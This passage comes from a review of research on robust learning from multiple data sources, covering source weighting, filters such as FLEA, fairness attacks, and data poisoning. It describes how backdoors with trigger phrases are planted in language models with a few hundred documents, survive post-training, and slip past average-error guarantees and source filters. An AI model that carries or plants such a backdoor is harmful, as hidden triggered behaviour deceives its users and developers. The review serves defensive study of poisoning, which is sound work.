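Konstantinov and Lampert used only linear classifiers on fixed features, and the discrepancy may be of little use for large neural networks. A network that can memorise a few hundred examples can perfectly fit the reference dataset and a source with its labels flipped at the same time. Every source then has a measured discrepancy of 1, so the discrepancy cannot be used to separate clean sources from corrupted ones.

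A source with good data can still have a large discrepancy from the reference dataset. If the reference X-rays come from one hospital, the method may give little or no weight to an honest hospital with different patients. The reference dataset must therefore be clean and also represent the people the model will be used on.

### What a reference dataset costs

Konstantinov and Lampert found that a relatively small clean dataset was enough in their experiments, but left open how the benefit depends on its size. The worst-case bound is discouraging because s(m_T) shrinks slowly as the dataset grows. Ignoring constants, it is about 0.1 for 100 examples, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 10,000. In the review experiment, however, 100 examples were already useful, even though the same examples had to be used to assess the sources, choose λ, and form part of the training set.

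Other defences against *data poisoning*, the deliberate manipulation of training data, need very different amounts of clean data. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) list methods that need 100 verified examples, several that need 1,000, and one that by default needs 10,000 on a standard image collection. They object that every example adds to the work of careful inspection, and that inspectors who confirm clean examples will also find poisoned ones, which most defences throw away. Their method compares each training example with a small verified set of clean and poisoned examples. On one benchmark, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned pictures in attacks that use no trigger, while discarding less than 2 per cent of the training data.

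Mistakes in the reference dataset can be more damaging than its small size. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) put one poisoned picture among the 100 clean ones that one detector used, and the share of poisoned examples the detector caught fell from 99.95 to 3.11 per cent. Human checking does not reliably prevent this. When an attack changed the picture slightly and left the label correct, inspectors did little better than chance at picking out clean examples.

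Methods that weight the data seem less fragile. In the same study, a training method called MW-Net reached 91 per cent accuracy when all 100 of its reference examples were labelled correctly and 82 per cent when 20 were labelled wrongly. Training without any defence reached 70 per cent. The 2019 method should also degrade gradually, because one bad example in 100 can change any rule's average loss on the reference dataset by at most 0.01, which adds at most 0.02 to the bound above.

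### Later alternatives

Some later methods try to avoid using trusted data. Zeng and colleagues extract a clean subset from the untrusted data by looking for a split where a model trained on one part predicts the other part badly. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2021), in *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources*, object that in federated learning nobody can vouch for supposedly trusted participants. They keep almost the same bound and the same trade-off controlled by λ, but they replace the discrepancy with each participant's loss under the shared model and compare it with the average loss of the best-performing participants. This requires corrupted participants to have higher losses and not to collude. The 2019 method does not need these conditions, both of which a coordinated majority could violate.

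Other researchers have kept the reference dataset and changed how it determines the weights. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, weight each example instead of each source. They calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the trained model's loss on a trusted target set, then adjust the weights to reduce that loss. Their method does not use the discrepancy, so it also works for large neural networks.

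They tested it on reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. Adding data that a platform had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users often made ordinary training worse, and the learned weights restored performance in almost all cases. Weights learned with a model of 0.5 billion parameters also improved models of up to 7 billion. But the flagged users had not designed their data to fool the weighting, so these experiments, like those from 2019, don't show how well the method handles data that is designed to do so.

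Driss and colleagues also asked whether trusted examples are more useful as training data or as a guide to the other data. With science, mathematics and coding as the target domain, they either trained on all the trusted pairs of answers or held back 250 pairs to set the weights and trained on the rest. Holding back 250 gave the lower test loss at every budget they tried, up to 6,796 pairs.

Researchers also weight data by source when the extra data may differ from the target data but nobody is trying to make harmful data look similar to it. In *Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite the 2019 paper as an example of weighted training and extend the approach to diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. *BEACON* (2026) applies the discrepancy-based weights of Awasthi and colleagues to training robots.

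## What do the results say about data poisoning today?

The 2020 theorem of Konstantinov and colleagues guarantees protection against poisoned data when the data are grouped by source, most groups are clean, the clean groups share a distribution, and each group is large. A consortium of hospitals comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but the web text that developers use to train large language models does not. Even where the conditions hold, the theorem limits only a model's average error, so it offers little assurance against a *backdoor*, which is planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger.

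### Do the assumptions fit modern training data?

Partner hospitals supply scans under contract, so a learner knows which hospital each scan came from. A company that trains on its users' data knows which account sent each example, though not always who is behind the account. On the web, the obvious choice is to treat each website as a source, but outsiders can often add text to other people's sites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) identifies this as a way for poisoned text to reach language models. In the 2020 theory, a site with a million honest pages and one planted comment counts as a corrupted source, so an attacker could corrupt most sources while changing almost none of the text.

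A clean majority is also more plausible among partners than online. An attacker must break into five hospitals to control half of a ten-hospital consortium, but one person can open many online accounts or register many websites. The 2020 model leaves this out because it fixes the number of sources before the adversary acts. If 1,000 honest users contribute data, an attacker who adds 1,000 fake accounts controls half of the sources, and the guarantee no longer applies. Treating all of one person's accounts as a single source would restore the honest majority, but the learner would have to find out which accounts belong to the same person.

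Hospitals with uncorrupted data have different patients but perform the same task. Websites contain recipes, court rulings and computer code, and developers want this variety. A site that looks unlike all the others may be corrupted, or it may be the only good source in a rare language, and a filter that compares sources cannot distinguish these cases.

The theorem also assumes that clean examples are independent random draws, whereas developers often choose new data after looking at what they already have. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies an adversary who sees the clean data and adds correctly labelled examples. These additions can raise the expected error of one otherwise near-optimal algorithm to 25 per cent. But a learner that picks a rule with the fewest training errors, as the 2020 filter does in its last step, keeps its usual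 guarantee however many such examples the adversary adds.

Even hospitals can have too little data for the filter to work. The brain-tumour study of Pati and colleagues averaged only about 89 patients per site. If each patient counts as one example and losses lie between 0 and 1, the filter's threshold is about 1.3 at δ = 0.05, before adding anything for the complexity of the class. No discrepancy can exceed 1, so the filter would have kept every site, including Site 48.

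Many sources in a web crawl supply only a few pages each, so the 2020 lower bound applies, and adding more small sites is not enough to remove the error from poisoning. If each site supplied only one page, each source would be a single example, and the problem would be the same as learning from a single dataset, where the error cannot be pushed below a fixed level. Comparing every pair of sources would also be impractical, since a million websites form about 500 billion pairs.

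### Why a low average error does not rule out a backdoor

Suppose a phrase appears in one of every million clean inputs, and a poisoned model makes a mistake on every input that contains it. This adds at most one in a million to the model's risk. A guarantee that the excess risk is below 0.01 would allow 10,000 times as much. But an attacker can cause the mistake at any time by typing the phrase.

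*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) distinguishes indiscriminate attacks, which try to raise a model's overall loss, from targeted attacks, which change its prediction on a particular input while affecting the overall loss as little as possible. The 2020 theorem limits the damage from indiscriminate attacks.

The filter can easily miss a backdoor too. With ten hospitals and 10,000 scans from each, its threshold is about 0.11 before the complexity term. If a corrupted hospital replaces 300 of its scans with falsely labelled scans that contain a trigger, any rule's average loss on that hospital's data changes by at most 0.03, so the hospital will normally pass the filter. No clean scan contains the trigger, so nothing in the other hospitals' data contradicts the false labels.

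Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) studied targeted attacks in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*. Their adversary sees the training data and the one example on which the learner will be tested, then changes a share η of the training data. For a class of VC dimension d, they proved that the lowest excess error a learner can guarantee is about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. More data does not lower this error. With d = 1 and η = 0.01, the error is about 10 per cent, ten times the corrupted share.

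The square root comes from a problem with a single input whose label is random, like a coin toss. At η = 0.01, a good learner should nearly always predict tails if 40 per cent of tosses are heads, and nearly always heads if 60 per cent are. So somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent, raising the share of heads by two percentage points must raise the learner's chance of predicting heads by about a tenth. The adversary chooses a coin in that two-point range, looks at the toss the learner must predict, and shifts the training data by one percentage point towards the opposite result.

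A learner that switches abruptly from tails to heads does much worse, because the adversary can fully control its prediction near the switching point. Hanneke and colleagues showed in 2022 that an adversary can drive any deterministic learner's error close to 1 in this way. Chornomaz and colleagues use a learner that avoids this by choosing its rule at random, giving better-fitting rules a higher probability.

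If an attacker can add only a fixed number of examples, η shrinks as the dataset grows. Gao and colleagues proved in 2021 that learning then succeeds even against targeted attacks. But this theory assumes that the test input comes from the same distribution as the clean data. An input containing a trigger the attacker invented does not, so adding clean data may do nothing to correct the model's response to it.

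### Poisoning experiments on language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The larger models were trained on more text, and each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

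The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest one. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the backdoor switched the model's output from English to German, and when the researchers fine-tuned existing models on 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples.

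Because a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model, Souly and colleagues argue that larger models are easier targets, since a bigger dataset gives the attacker more places to plant them. If the attacker needed a fixed share of the data instead, larger models would be harder to poison. Suppose the 250 documents came from 250 different sites in a crawl of ten million sites. The corrupted share α would be 0.0025 per cent. Under the 2020 theory, a share that small is almost harmless, which may well be right for average error.

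Average error does depend on the poisoned share. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models with much larger poisoned shares and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The harm was roughly proportional to εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and the exponent a is not a whole number. Under standard smoothness assumptions, the exponent would be 2, so halving the poisoned share would cut the harm to a quarter.

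Halder and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. A learner that limits the influence of these examples to reduce the harm from poisoning also loses some of that information. In one version of their simplified model, a is 1.5 when data are plentiful relative to the number of parameters, and about 0.67 otherwise. At 0.67, cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth of its original size still leaves about a twentieth of the harm.

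Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, but they did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that some planted behaviour survives post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, though with a far larger share of the data poisoned, 0.1 per cent. In one test of the 4-billion-parameter model, the behaviour appeared in 1.1 per cent of responses to the trigger after pretraining, 16.2 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, and 12.5 per cent after final reinforcement learning. Without the trigger, it appeared in at most 0.06 per cent of responses in comparable tests, so ordinary testing could easily miss it.

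Souly and colleagues call for more research on filtering data before training and on searching finished models for backdoors. Filtering may not be enough, because Bouaziz and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can learn a planted response that never appears in its training data. Defenders have one advantage that the 2020 theory leaves out. In the theory the adversary moves last, but in practice, as Souly and colleagues point out, the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and the developer can inspect the data and the model afterwards.

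### When some data are more suspect than others

A developer may trust a partner hospital more than an anonymous website. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, give each data point its own known probability of corruption. For estimating the average of bounded data, they proved that a simple strategy is the best possible up to a constant factor. The learner picks a threshold t and uses only the points whose probability of corruption is at most t. If there are n(t) such points, the squared error is of order

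1/n(t) + t².

Suppose a developer has 100 verified examples, 10,000 from partners with a 5 per cent chance of corruption, and a million from the web with a 40 per cent chance. The formula gives 0.01 for the verified examples alone, 0.0026 with the partners' data added, and 0.16 with everything included. The developer should leave out the web data, even though they make up 99 per cent of the total.

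Chaudhuri and colleagues also give a weighted version, in which a point's weight falls linearly as its probability of corruption rises, until the weight reaches zero. The 2019 method's weights depend on discrepancy in the same way. The corruption probabilities need to be accurate only to within a constant factor, and a developer can often estimate them from a source's past performance. But the theorems cover only averages and linear regression, not the training of neural networks.

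### How poisoning can make a model unfair

A low average error can also hide harm to a small group. In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) studied an adversary who controls a random share α of a single dataset. They proved that in some learning problems this adversary can force any learner to return a biased rule, however much data the learner has.

One of their measures of bias is the *demographic parity* gap, the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. If the smaller group makes up a share P₀ of the population, the adversary can, with a probability of at least one half, widen the gap by at least α/(2P₀), up to a maximum of 1. The rule can still be as accurate as possible. With 1 per cent corruption, the gap can grow by at least 1 percentage point if the groups are equal in size, and by at least 10 if the minority is 5 per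 cent of the population. In the second case, a dataset of 1,000 people includes only about 50 from the minority, so ten corrupted records can have a large effect.

*Equal opportunity* compares the groups only among people who should get a positive decision, such as patients who are ill. If a tenth of each group is ill, the ill members of a 5 per cent minority are only 0.5 per cent of the population. By Konstantinov and Lampert's formula, corrupting 1 per cent of the data can then widen the gap in detection rates by about 95 percentage points, again without any loss of accuracy.

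These figures apply to problems constructed for the proofs, and real datasets may be less vulnerable. Still, a bias that leaves accuracy unchanged could go unnoticed for a long time, especially if the system makes decisions without recording which group people belong to.

As with accuracy, grouped data make protection possible. In *FLEA*, Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) developed a filter that compares every pair of sources on three measures and adds up the results. The measures are the discrepancy, the *disparity* (the largest difference, over all rules, in how unfair a rule looks on the two sources), and the difference in the minority's share of each source.

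With five sources, FLEA gives each one a score equal to its third-smallest total, counting its total of zero with itself. If two sources are corrupted, each clean source resembles two other clean ones, so its score is small. A corrupted source has only one other corrupted source to match, so its score is small only if it also resembles a clean source. FLEA keeps the three sources with the lowest scores and trains on their combined data. Because it ranks sources instead of using a worst-case threshold, it works with much less data than the 2020 filter.

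Iofinova and colleagues tested FLEA on linear classifiers, with gender as the protected attribute. In one experiment, they split the Adult dataset, a standard test of income prediction, into five sources. In another, they used US census data grouped by state into 51 sources, each with up to 10,000 records. The table gives the worst accuracy and the worst fairness across ten kinds of manipulation and the unaltered data. Fairness is 100 minus the demographic parity gap in percentage points.

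| Method | Adult, 2 of 5 corrupted: accuracy / fairness | Census, 20 of 51 corrupted | Census, 25 of 51 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data merged | 66.2 / 77.6 | 71.2 / 73.4 | 58.2 / 73.9 |
| 2020 filter | 69.3 / 77.6 | 71.2 / 73.4 | 58.2 / 73.9 |
| Majority vote of separate models | 69.9 / 90.9 | 71.9 / 81.7 | 65.8 / 60.4 |
| FLEA | 70.2 / 97.9 | 75.3 / 99.4 | 74.0 / 94.2 |
| Clean sources only | 70.3 / 98.2 | 75.3 / 99.7 | 75.1 / 99.6 |

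FLEA's results were close to those from training on the clean sources alone, even when almost half of the sources were corrupted. The 2020 filter made no difference on the census data, which confirms that its thresholds are too loose for datasets of this size. But none of the manipulations was designed to get past FLEA, so the experiments don't show how well it would work against an attacker who knew the method.

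FLEA's guarantee requires most sources to be clean and the clean sources to closely resemble the target population. If a minority group makes up 5 per cent of the population, the probability of any event must differ by less than about 0.3 percentage points between a clean source and the target. Real hospitals differ by more, and the states in the census experiment almost certainly do too, so FLEA worked in conditions its theorem does not cover. With the recommended setting, FLEA discards nearly half of the sources even if all are clean. It also trains two classifiers for every pair of sources, or 2,550 for 51 sources.

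Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues showed in 2023 that companies training a model together may gain from sending misleading updates if they are competitors. They designed incentives that make honesty the better choice and let the group learn about as well as if everyone cooperated.

### What carries over to practice

The theorems support keeping a record of where data came from. The 2020 paper proves that no learner can be robust if it merges the sources first, and Iofinova and colleagues point out that the same is true for fairness. A natural inference is that developers should also record who wrote a web page and who controls the site. Such records would help them spot an attacker with many accounts and remove a bad source they discover only after training.

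The case for filtering or weighting sources before merging them rests partly on experiments, because the theorems do not show that any practical filter beats merging everything unfiltered on a particular dataset. FLEA's results suggest that filtering can help a great deal when there are a few dozen large sources, but the benefit is unproven for web crawls.

The evidence for keeping some verified data also comes mainly from experiments, including those with the 2019 weighting method. Konstantinov and Lampert also recommend using verified data to check a model's fairness before deployment. This check requires enough people from small groups. In the example with a 5 per cent minority, 1,000 randomly chosen patients would include only about five who are both ill and in the minority, too few to measure a detection rate. Verified data are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because they will rarely contain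 the trigger, so developers have to search for backdoors separately.
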